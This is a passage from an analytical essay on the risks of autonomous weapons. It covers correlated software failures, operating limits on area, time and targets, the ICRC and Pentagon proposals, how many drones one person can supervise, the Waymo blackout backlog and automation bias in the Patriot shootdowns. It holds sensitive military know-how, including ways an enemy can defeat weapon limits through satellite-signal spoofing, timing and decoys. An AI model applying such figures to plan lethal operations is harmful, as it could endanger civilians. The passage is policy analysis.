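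If four different software versions each run 50 drones, a flaw in one version causes 200 wrong engagements, at 4 per drone. If each version has the same 0.0005 chance of a mass failure, such failures become four times as frequent and a quarter as large, so the average stays at 0.4 wrong engagements. Using four versions is worthwhile if 800 wrong engagements in one day would be more than four times as bad as 200, for example because they would start a war, but not if splitting the budget leaves each version with a quarter of the testing and makes all four less reliable.

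### The condition for flat risk

The same model gives the condition for enlarging a fleet without raising total risk. Let N be the number of drones, d the number of wrong engagements per failing drone, p the chance that a drone fails independently of the others, and q the chance that a shared flaw causes failures.

average wrong engagements per mission = N × d × (p + q)

For 200 drones, the expected damage is 200 × 4 × 0.0015, or 1.2, where 4 is the damage per failure (d) and 0.0015 is the combined chance of failure (p + q). To keep the expected damage at 1.2 as the fleet grows, d × (p + q) has to fall in proportion. If d stays at 4, 2,000 drones need a combined chance of failure of 0.00015. If the force also makes each drone stop for a check after one engagement, d falls to 1 and the chance of failure needs to fall only to 0.0006. Limiting the damage per failure is often easier than lowering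 the chance of failure, partly because very low failure rates are so hard to prove.

Keeping the worst case flat is harder. If k is the number of software versions, and no two of them fail together, then:

worst case = N × d ÷ k

The formula does not include the chances of failure, so better reliability makes the worst case less likely without reducing its size. With 2,000 drones and a check after every engagement, a force needs three versions of its targeting software to keep the worst case below the original 800. With 10,000 drones it needs 13, and probably no military would write, test and update that many. The force could instead keep no more than 800 armed drones in the air at once, since N includes only drones in use, but it would then lose most of the advantage of owning 10,000.

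### Does different software fail differently?

The figures for four versions assume that different programs fail in different circumstances. Engineers have long relied on this assumption in N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for controlling its wing flaps and slats. Railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden also used two programs, and turned red if they disagreed.

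In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Working separately at two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs.

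The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on later repeats of the experiment, calculates that independent failures would have produced multiple failures on only about 127 inputs, a tenth as many.

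The students made similar mistakes because they found the same things difficult. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, including programs by students at different universities.

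The experiment covered one short program written by students, and some supporters of N-version programming attacked it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing their work. They had concluded only that diverse software may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their data give some support for using it. Of the roughly 16,500 inputs that caused at least one program to fail, about 12 in 13 caused only one to fail, although a single bad program that failed 9,656 times inflates that share.

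AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, which removes the main practical objection to N-version programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two of the 48 failed together, compared with 115 expected by chance. Using different programming languages did not solve the problem, since 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

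Majority voting still reduced failures. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs, and the highest fell from 10,469 to 419. Much of this improvement occurred because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so two of these often outvoted a faulty one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 224 programming problems and 12 AI models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24 percent. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a concern for weapons, because their worst failures are likely to come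 from situations that the designers rarely saw.

It is unclear whether better AI will make diversity easier. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions in that study, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The two findings may both be right, since the models in the 2025 paper mostly chose answers, while those Nogueira and colleagues tested wrote programs.

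A force that wants diverse software therefore can't assume that using different suppliers is enough, especially if they train their recognition software on the same images. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends checking measures of diversity against actual failures. That works when failures are common enough to compare. For software that almost never fails, Butler and Finelli argue in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently.

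The protection gained from having several versions also depends on how a force uses them. Giving each quarter of the fleet a different program limits the size of a mass failure, but drones running a flawed version will still attack the wrong targets. Putting several programs on every drone, and letting the drone fire only if they all agree, would prevent any wrong attack that just one program selected. The drone would then need more computing power and would miss some real targets, just as the Gothenburg signals must sometimes have stopped trains unnecessarily. Neither arrangement helps if all the programs make the same mistake.

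### Lower error rates and higher totals

Even without common-mode failures, a weapon with a very low error rate can kill the wrong people if it has enough chances to err. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing everyone on board. These were two of the system's 11 engagements, a rate of 18 percent, which Army investigators called "unacceptable". But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that the 60 deployed batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which would make the error rate per chance lower still.

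With Waymo's reported 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, driving would have to increase twentyfold before the number of serious crashes returned to its old level. Gioino reports that autonomous vehicles will probably increase total driving, as empty taxis cruise between fares and commuters accept longer trips. But a twentyfold increase is hard to imagine, so robotaxis should still reduce serious crashes if Waymo's figure is right and holds as the fleet grows.

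Weapons may have much less room for growth before total harm rises. The Ukrainian hit rates were about 15 percent without automatic guidance and 75 percent with it. As an illustration, if better recognition also cut the share of hits on wrong targets from 5 percent to 2 percent, the old drones would make 150 hits in 1,000 missions, of which 7.5 on average would be wrong. The new drones would make 750 hits, of which 15 would be wrong. Wrong hits would double over the same number of missions, even though each hit would be less likely to be wrong.

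If the commander needed only 150 hits, the new drones could make them in 200 missions with three wrong hits, fewer than half as many as before. The number of wrong hits therefore depends on whether the force uses its better drones to fly fewer missions or to attack more targets. The growth in Ukraine's medium- and long-range sorties suggests that an army at war will usually attack more targets.

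## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

A commander who won't be able to correct a weapon in flight can still set limits before launch on what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These operating limits cap the damage even if nobody notices that the weapon is failing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also considers these limits a legal necessity. The laws of war require a person to judge whether each attack is lawful, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike or when. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user must therefore make sure before activation that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Nobody could do that for a drone that hunts vehicles across a province for a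 day, but a user could check all the possible strikes by a weapon that attacks only submarines in one stretch of deep water.

| Limit | How a force can enforce it | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Library of approved target signatures | Inherent hazard and the number of wrong targets within reach |
| Area | Software boundary, fuel, an anchor | Reach |
| Duration | Timer, fuel or battery, self-destruct device | Time until the weapon stops |
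| Number of engagements | Ammunition, or a counter that requires new approval | Wrong attacks per failing weapon |
| Warhead size | Construction of the weapon | Harm per engagement |

Physical limits are cruder than software limits but harder to abuse. A commander under pressure can extend a software boundary with a few keystrokes but cannot add fuel to a drone in flight.

### The main proposals

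On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". They would set "limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use" for all other autonomous weapons. These weapons could attack only certain targets, such as "military objectives by nature", in places without civilians, and a person would have to supervise them.

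The 2026 position paper keeps this structure but explicitly includes the number of engagements in the limits on scale. It also requires a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism wherever effective supervision and timely intervention aren't feasible. The ICRC wanted states to open treaty negotiations on this basis in November 2026, and its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The diplomats' draft from the GGE on LAWS contains similar limits and usefully adds that the weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's involvement.

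Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, proposed a looser approach in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). His seven principles require a human chain of command to oversee every use of these weapons, and only people may decide to start an attack that may kill. Responsibility never passes to the machine, and users must know enough about the weapon, target and surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful. Once a person has started an attack, the weapon may finish it alone "within authorized sets of legal, ethical, operational, spatial, and temporal bounds". Supervision during the attack is "discretionary, not mandatory". Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not working as intended and investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

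Work opposes compulsory supervision, citing weapons like the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small "skeets" over a group of armoured vehicles. Each skeet picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. Work adds that a blanket rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which would cause more collateral damage.

A single clause in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The clause sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a six-hour search of 500 square kilometres complies as long as the weapon stays within those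 limits.

The ICRC, Work and the Pentagon all accept limits on area and time, but they disagree about who should set them. The ICRC wants a treaty to impose some of these limits on everyone, while Work and the Pentagon leave commanders to decide how wide the limits are, subject to the laws of war. Commanders know the situation better than treaty drafters do, but they also have the strongest reasons to stretch the limits.

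### Which objects a weapon may attack

American designers have usually enforced target limits with a library of approved target signatures. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with the library and attacks only if it finds a match. Limiting targets reduces harm by excluding the most hazardous kinds of attack and by leaving fewer objects that could trigger the weapon by mistake.

The ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, military radars and tanks. A bridge or a hotel becomes a lawful target only in certain circumstances, for example while troops are using it, and a weapon launched earlier can't be relied on to detect when they leave. Some military objects are also easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect one type of submarine, but a weapon that targets utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily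 attack similar trucks carrying refugees. The propane tank that a Russian drone was apparently seeking in Zaporizhzhia would not qualify as a target under the ICRC's limit.

The restriction rules out some militarily useful attacks. If an army moved its ammunition in ordinary lorries, its opponent could not use autonomous weapons against them, however valuable the cargo.

### Should weapons be allowed to target people?

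The strongest legal argument against letting autonomous systems target people is that a person can gain or lose protection from attack within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may look similar to a sensor. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help. Some governments treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, and the laws of war forbid fighting on that basis.

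There is also an ethical argument that would hold even with perfect sensors. A soldier can choose, out of mercy, to spare someone they may lawfully shoot, but nobody makes that choice when a weapon fires whenever its sensors find a match. The ICRC (2021) calls such a killing "death by algorithm".

The history of landmines supports a ban rather than restrictions alone. In 1996 states agreed on rules that included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. Most states soon decided these rules were not enough for mines triggered by people, and in 1997 adopted a treaty banning them. SIPRI (2020), a Swedish peace research institute, concludes in a study with the ICRC that warning signs and fences failed to reduce the risk to civilians.

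People make lethal mistakes too. CNAS reports that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, and that human operators made most of those errors. Better recognition software might have prevented some of them. The ICRC replies that the fair comparison is between a person who chooses a target and a person who launches a weapon without choosing its target. This is a good reply because a force can give the same software to a soldier who still makes the decision. Some armed forces already do something like this with remote-controlled sentry guns at borders and bases. These guns pick out human targets but, as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, fire only when an operator authorises it.

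Supporters can still cite cases where jamming makes approval impossible, or a fenced strip that no civilian can enter. The danger to civilians there is small, but soldiers can still surrender or be too badly hurt to fight.

The proposed ban would protect a soldier on foot but not soldiers inside a tank. This distinction is debatable, because an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank usually endangers its crew. The legal argument justifies the distinction fairly well, since a tank is a military object whoever is in it. The ethical argument is harder to limit to people on foot, and SIPRI acknowledges that crewed vehicles and occupied buildings raise similar concerns.

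Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons designed to kill people, but they would need senior approval. It exempts some supervised defensive weapons from review by senior officials, but only if they attack "materiel targets". The ICRC argues that its proposed ban would fit present practice, in which autonomous weapons attack objects. That argument has been harder to maintain since Ukraine recovered V2U drones whose software had reportedly learned to recognise people.

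### Area and duration

Fixing a weapon in place is the simplest way to limit its area. The CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, was anchored to the deep seabed and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. A moving weapon usually depends on a software boundary, with its fuel as a backup. But the closer the target area, the more fuel the weapon has left for searching. The LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon that never entered service, could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), or search a larger area after a shorter flight.

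A timer limits how long a failure can last when nobody can intervene. In the damage model, a ten-minute timer is no worse than a supervisor who takes ten minutes to stop a failing drone.

The older the information about a moving target's position, the larger the area a weapon needs to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 9 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 270 square kilometres. After half an hour, the radius grows to about 28 kilometres and the area to about 2,400 square kilometres. Because tripling the delay makes the area nine times as large, faster missiles and more recent sightings allow tighter limits on the search area.

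### Ten minutes or six hours

A loitering weapon that may attack only radars could still attack a civilian object whose signal it misidentifies as an enemy radar's. Such an object is more likely to appear during the search if a commander lets the weapon search 500 square kilometres for six hours than if the commander limits it to 5 square kilometres for ten minutes.

Let λ be the rate at which such objects appear per square kilometre per hour, A the area and T the time. If they appear independently of one another, then:

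expected number of civilian objects = λ × A × T

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−λ × A × T)

Suppose that one appears per hour in every 1,000 square kilometres, so λ is 0.001.

| | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 5 km² | 500 km² |
| Time | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Area × time | 0.83 km²-hours | 3,000 km²-hours |
| Expected civilian objects | 0.0008 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one | About 1 in 1,200 | 95 percent |

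The larger search has 100 times the area and 36 times the duration, so the expected number of civilian objects is 3,600 times as high. The chance of at least one appearing rises less steeply because it can't exceed 100 percent. An object that appears won't necessarily be attacked, because the weapon might not detect it, or might destroy a real radar first and end its mission.

The formula fits objects that appear inside the area, for example when a boat's crew switches on its radar. The number of objects that enter from outside depends more on the length of the boundary. If both areas are square, the larger one has a boundary ten times as long, so about 360 times as many objects would enter it over 36 times the duration. The number of objects already inside at launch depends only on the area, and a commander can check for them much more easily in 5 square kilometres than in 500.

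Splitting a campaign into small searches doesn't automatically make it safer. Covering 500 square kilometres for six hours would take 3,600 of the small missions, and together they would encounter the same expected number of civilian objects as one large mission. Limiting each mission's area and duration helps only if the commander uses fresh information to choose where and when to search, or cancels missions when civilians are nearby.

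### Number of attacks and size of warhead

Ammunition sets a firm limit on the number of attacks. Software can set a lower one by making the weapon wait for new approval. International law already has a limit of this kind. To be exempt from the ban on cluster munitions, a weapon with explosive submunitions must carry fewer than ten, each designed to engage "a single target object" and able to destroy or deactivate itself. The CBU-105 would not be exempt because it carries 40 skeets.

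A limit per weapon doesn't limit the total if a force can launch more weapons, so a commander who wants to limit the worst case also needs a limit for the whole group. Drones without a link can't share a running count, so the commander has to divide the group's allowance among them before launch.

A smaller warhead reduces the harm from each wrong attack but does not make wrong attacks less likely. Better accuracy makes smaller warheads possible. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, according to CNAS, and the Air Corps sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time to compensate. Guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet or less, so they need much less explosive. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, so a warhead with one-eighth of the explosive affects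 about a quarter of the area. Fragments can fly beyond that area, and even a small warhead can kill everyone in a car. A force also loses some of the benefit if it must make four small attacks instead of one large one, because each attack is another chance to hit the wrong object.

These gains came mostly from weapons whose targets a person had chosen. They show that guidance reduces collateral damage, but they are poor evidence that letting weapons choose their own targets would reduce it further.

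### How the limits can fail

Conditions in the area may change after launch. Soldiers may borrow a civilian truck in the morning and return it at noon, or set up a radar next to an apartment block. A shorter mission leaves less time for such changes, but a weapon can still hit the wrong object in its first minute. SIPRI concludes that people would need to supervise autonomous weapons in all but the most static and predictable surroundings.

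A software boundary works only if the weapon measures its position correctly. A square of 5 square kilometres is about 2.2 kilometres wide, so an enemy who falsifies the satellite signal by three kilometres to the east or west could make the weapon search entirely outside the approved area. Limiting fuel wouldn't prevent this, because a drone that flies at 180 kilometres an hour can travel 30 kilometres on ten minutes of fuel. The weapon could check the satellite signal against its motion sensors or images of the terrain and abandon the search if they don't match, but an enemy might then send false signals just to stop the search.

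The target category may also be too broad. Airports, weather services and fishing boats all use radar, so a weapon that attacks "radars" needs a library of specific military models. Even a narrow library can grow during a war as commanders ask for more targets. The diplomats' draft would stop a weapon from loosening its own limits, but a commander could still loosen them before the next launch. A match with the library also does not establish that an attack is lawful, because the weapon may not recognise that civilians are standing beside the radar.

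Finally, an enemy can learn the limits. If radar crews know that a weapon searches for ten minutes, they can switch off for eleven. They can also stay just outside the usual search area, or set out decoys to use up the permitted attacks. SIPRI warned in 2020 that autonomous systems could be "easily tricked and defeated by an intelligent adversary". Better recognition software doesn't make a fixed timer less predictable, but commanders can vary the limits from mission to mission. Even if the enemy avoids attack by switching off its air defence radars, those radars can't guide missiles while they are off.

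### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

The main military objection to tight limits is that a commander who knows where a target will be for the next ten minutes hardly needs an autonomous weapon. If the target is a radar, for example, an anti-radiation missile such as HARM could hit it. Autonomy is most useful when the target is hidden, mobile or out of radio range, but tight limits are also most likely to make the weapon miss such targets.

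The LOCAAS supports this objection. The Pentagon developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then moved, so it needed a large search area to be useful. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have let operators supervise it, but would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

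Not every limit has to be tight. The number of civilian objects a weapon meets depends on λ × A × T, so a force can allow a larger area or a longer time if λ is low enough. The CAPTOR mine could wait on the seabed without supervision because there were no civilian objects around it, it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. On the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, λ might be a thousandth of its value in the radar example. A weapon operating over 500 square kilometres for six hours would then have a 0.3 percent chance of meeting a civilian object, compared with 95 percent in the radar example.

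Existing practice shows that these limits still allow useful weapons. The ICRC lists ship defences against missiles, protection systems on tanks and loitering weapons that attack radars, most of which work for short periods or in places without civilians. Naval targets and military radars suit these limits well because they are distinctive and often far from civilians.

The reply helps much less when a brigade is looking for supply trucks near a town. Civilian vehicles are common there and look like the targets, so λ is high, and a search small enough to be safe would probably find nothing. If the brigade still wants to use many drones, it needs people to check what the drones find.

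## How many systems one person can supervise

A brigade that needs people to check its drones' findings can use only as many drones as those people can keep up with. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note that this number varies too much with the task, the controls and the machines' behaviour for a universal figure to be practical. It also depends on which parts of the work people still have to do.

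### Three jobs in one attack

Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can have in an attack. The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target, such as steering it. The moral agent judges whether the attack is right, for example whether the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. The fail-safe watches for malfunctions or changed circumstances and stops the attack if necessary.

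An American F-15E crew did all three within seconds on 17 April 1999, during the air war over Kosovo. They had launched a bomb at the reported position of a Serbian radar, and the weapons officer was steering it using video from the bomb's infrared camera. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A satellite-guided bomb would have needed no steering, but to save the church the crew would still have needed a view of the target area and a link to abort the attack.

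Automation can take over much of the operator's job and often does it better, as the hit rates of Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance suggest. Scharre expects the other two jobs to be far harder to automate, since moral judgment involves responsibility and a fail-safe has to handle situations nobody planned for. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a similar argument from experience leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but doubts that more data will teach software to judge whether a child crouching beside a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

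When machines steer themselves, one person can supervise many of them. How many depends on how often each machine needs a human judgment and how long each judgment takes.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of systems one person can supervise effectively the fan-out. A simple formula estimates it:

fan-out = (time a system can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

Suppose a drone can search alone for 29 minutes and 15 seconds, then needs someone to spend 45 seconds checking what it has found. While it searches, the supervisor has time to check 39 other drones, because 29.25 ÷ 0.75 is 39. One person can therefore supervise 40 drones in total, a fan-out of 40. An FPV drone that a pilot has to steer all the time has a fan-out of 1.

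The formula leaves out the time the supervisor needs, when switching drones, to work out where the next one is and what its camera is showing. If that takes 15 seconds, each check takes a minute and the fan-out falls from 40 to 30.

The formula also assumes that each drone needs help just as the supervisor finishes with another. Real requests arrive unevenly. The supervisor may be idle for two minutes and then receive four requests at once, and can't use the idle time to answer them in advance.

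A high fan-out also doesn't guarantee good control. If the drones could search alone for twice as long, one person could keep about 80 of them working. But a drone that went wrong just after a check would then go almost an hour before anyone checked it again.

### What happens when requests queue

Each drone in the example sends two requests an hour. Thirty drones therefore send 60 requests an hour, which take 45 minutes to check, or 75 percent of the supervisor's time. Sixty drones would need 90 minutes of checking every hour, or 150 percent of the supervisor's time.

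| Drones | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percent | 8 seconds |
| 20 | 50 percent | 23 seconds |
| 30 | 75 percent | 68 seconds |
| 36 | 90 percent | About 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 60 | 150 percent | Keeps growing |

These waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that every check takes exactly 45 seconds. Checks of varying length would make the waits longer. Going from 20 drones to 30 triples the average wait, and adding another six triples it again.

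If a drone can safely wait only 30 seconds on average, one person can supervise about 22 drones. If switching also takes 15 seconds, the limit falls to 15 drones, compared with 40 under the simple formula.

The effect of using 60 drones depends on whether they wait for an answer. If they wait, they send no new requests in the meantime, so the backlog levels off with about 20 drones idle at any time. The supervisor still answers only 80 requests an hour, as with 40 drones, so the last 20 drones add nothing. If they carry on without an answer, they keep adding force, but at least a third of what they find goes unchecked.

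The waits get much longer if something like fog or a new kind of decoy affects every drone at once. If all 30 need help at the same time, the supervisor clears the last one after 22.5 minutes. Many off-the-shelf drones have batteries that last about 20 minutes, so the last in the queue might already be on the ground. Clearing all 30 within two minutes would take 15 supervisors, or one for every two drones.

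Sharing supervisors shortens the wait for ordinary requests. If ten people supervise 300 drones together and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls from 68 seconds to a few seconds. But if all 300 drones send requests at once, the last one still waits more than 20 minutes, because there are still 30 drones per person.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote staff work as a shared pool of this kind. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Agents respond to questions from the cars rather than watching them. A car sends a question when its software is uncertain, and an agent usually answers within seconds, then takes the next question from any car. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says the cars resolve most questions themselves before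 an agent replies.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that kept some cars waiting at intersections.

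Just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

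If a check takes 45 seconds, 70 agents can make 5,600 checks an hour. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed one, the agents could have finished in an hour and a quarter. The average number of requests was therefore probably manageable, and the backlog suggests that the requests came in bunches or took much longer than usual, or that few agents were free to take them. Nobody outside the company can tell which. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all of them refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.

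The order of the queue also mattered, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car separately. A swarm of drones would have a similar problem if the most urgent request were 25th in line.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, although the cars' cautious design produced the surge in confirmation requests, which Waymo had adopted when its fleet was smaller. Waymo has since changed the system to alert the whole fleet to a power cut, after which the cars cross dark intersections without requesting confirmation, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on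 stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

This removes the requests instead of adding staff to answer them, so it will still work with a much larger fleet. However, no person checks those crossings any more, and a mistaken message could affect every car at once. An army could similarly let drones decide more for themselves when requests pile up, but an enemy could then deliberately overload the supervisors to remove the human check.

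### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can direct a very large group comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams in the programme sent robots into mock towns at Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's "swarm commander" during the final exercise. The team brought 183 vehicles (139 drones and 44 ground robots), according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023).

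Over about ten days, the commander directed more than 100 vehicles at a time through a virtual reality headset. The researchers estimated the commander's workload from physiological sensors and also collected the commander's own ratings. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said the overload typically lasted three to five minutes. It occurred, for instance, on a day when winds of up to 29 miles per hour caused trouble for the drones.

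The commander could manage so many vehicles because they rarely needed individual attention. Most followed a plan the team had prepared in advance. To change the plan, the commander chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, adjusted it and sent it to a whole group. Workload rose while the commander adjusted a play and dropped after the vehicles received it. Drones with low batteries automatically requested replacements. In terms of the fan-out formula, the commander was supervising perhaps a handful of groups, each of which could be left alone for long periods.

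The exercise is good evidence that one person can move 100 robots and assign them tasks, but weak evidence that one person can approve all their attacks. The researchers measured workload and completed missions, not how reliably the commander would have noticed a wrong target. The commander also used a system that the same team had built, and colleagues on the ground charged batteries and retrieved robots.

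Delivery drones are easier to supervise. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) estimated the workload of people supervising drones for the delivery company Wing. The overall estimates never approached the overload threshold, even in tests with bad weather or other unexpected events. But people with too little to do may stop paying attention.

A supervisor's load can also change suddenly when drones crash or a colleague hands over a group. Hunt and colleagues tested this by showing 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. When the number of drones rose by eight from one clip to the next, the volunteers were less accurate than when it stayed the same. When the number fell by only two, they tended to report either as much effort as before the drop or more than they did at a steady number,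 as if they were still tired from the larger group. The samples were small and the task was artificial, but the results suggest that someone who can handle 24 drones in a steady routine may do worse just after taking over eight more.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to accept a mistake even when they have plenty of time to check. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the best-known military example, though only one of them fits the definition well.

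On 24 March, a Patriot battery's software misclassified the British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. An electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have corrected the error, but it also failed, as it had in many exercises. The battery was in semi-autonomous mode, but its operator accepted the classification and approved the shot.

Crews then kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, probably because of electromagnetic interference, a battery displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The battery was in an automatic firing mode, so it fired at once, and the missile hit an American F/A-18. This operator had trusted a false track, but the fatal mistake was switching to "ready" without knowing or remembering that the battery would fire automatically.

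Neither crew was supervising dozens of systems, so a low fan-out doesn't guarantee a good check. Training and clear controls also matter. Scharre still thinks people limited the damage, because they could intervene once they knew something was wrong. Stopping a weapon after an obvious mistake is easier than catching the first mistake in advance. Even so, the day after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar.

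Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on a larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so trained crews may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that training of a day or less, like Ukraine's, may give soldiers confidence in the software without teaching them when it fails.

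### How C-RAM divides the work

C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, combines automatic and human checks in a better way. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds, and its software marks a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft. An operator presses the button that lets the weapon fire only after confirming that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

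In the Tornado case, the operator relied on the system's mistaken identification. C-RAM's no-fire sectors don't depend on how the system classifies the target, so they can prevent a shot at a friendly aircraft even if the software misidentifies it and the operator agrees. The operator may still notice something the software's designers never considered.

Scharre gives no error rate for C-RAM, so its advantage over Patriot is inferred from its design, not measured. C-RAM's task is also easier, because few friendly objects fly like a mortar round. The operator has only seconds to decide, which makes it tempting to press the button every time.

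Automatic checks should also catch people's mistakes. The robotaxi companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. But National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### When approval becomes a formality

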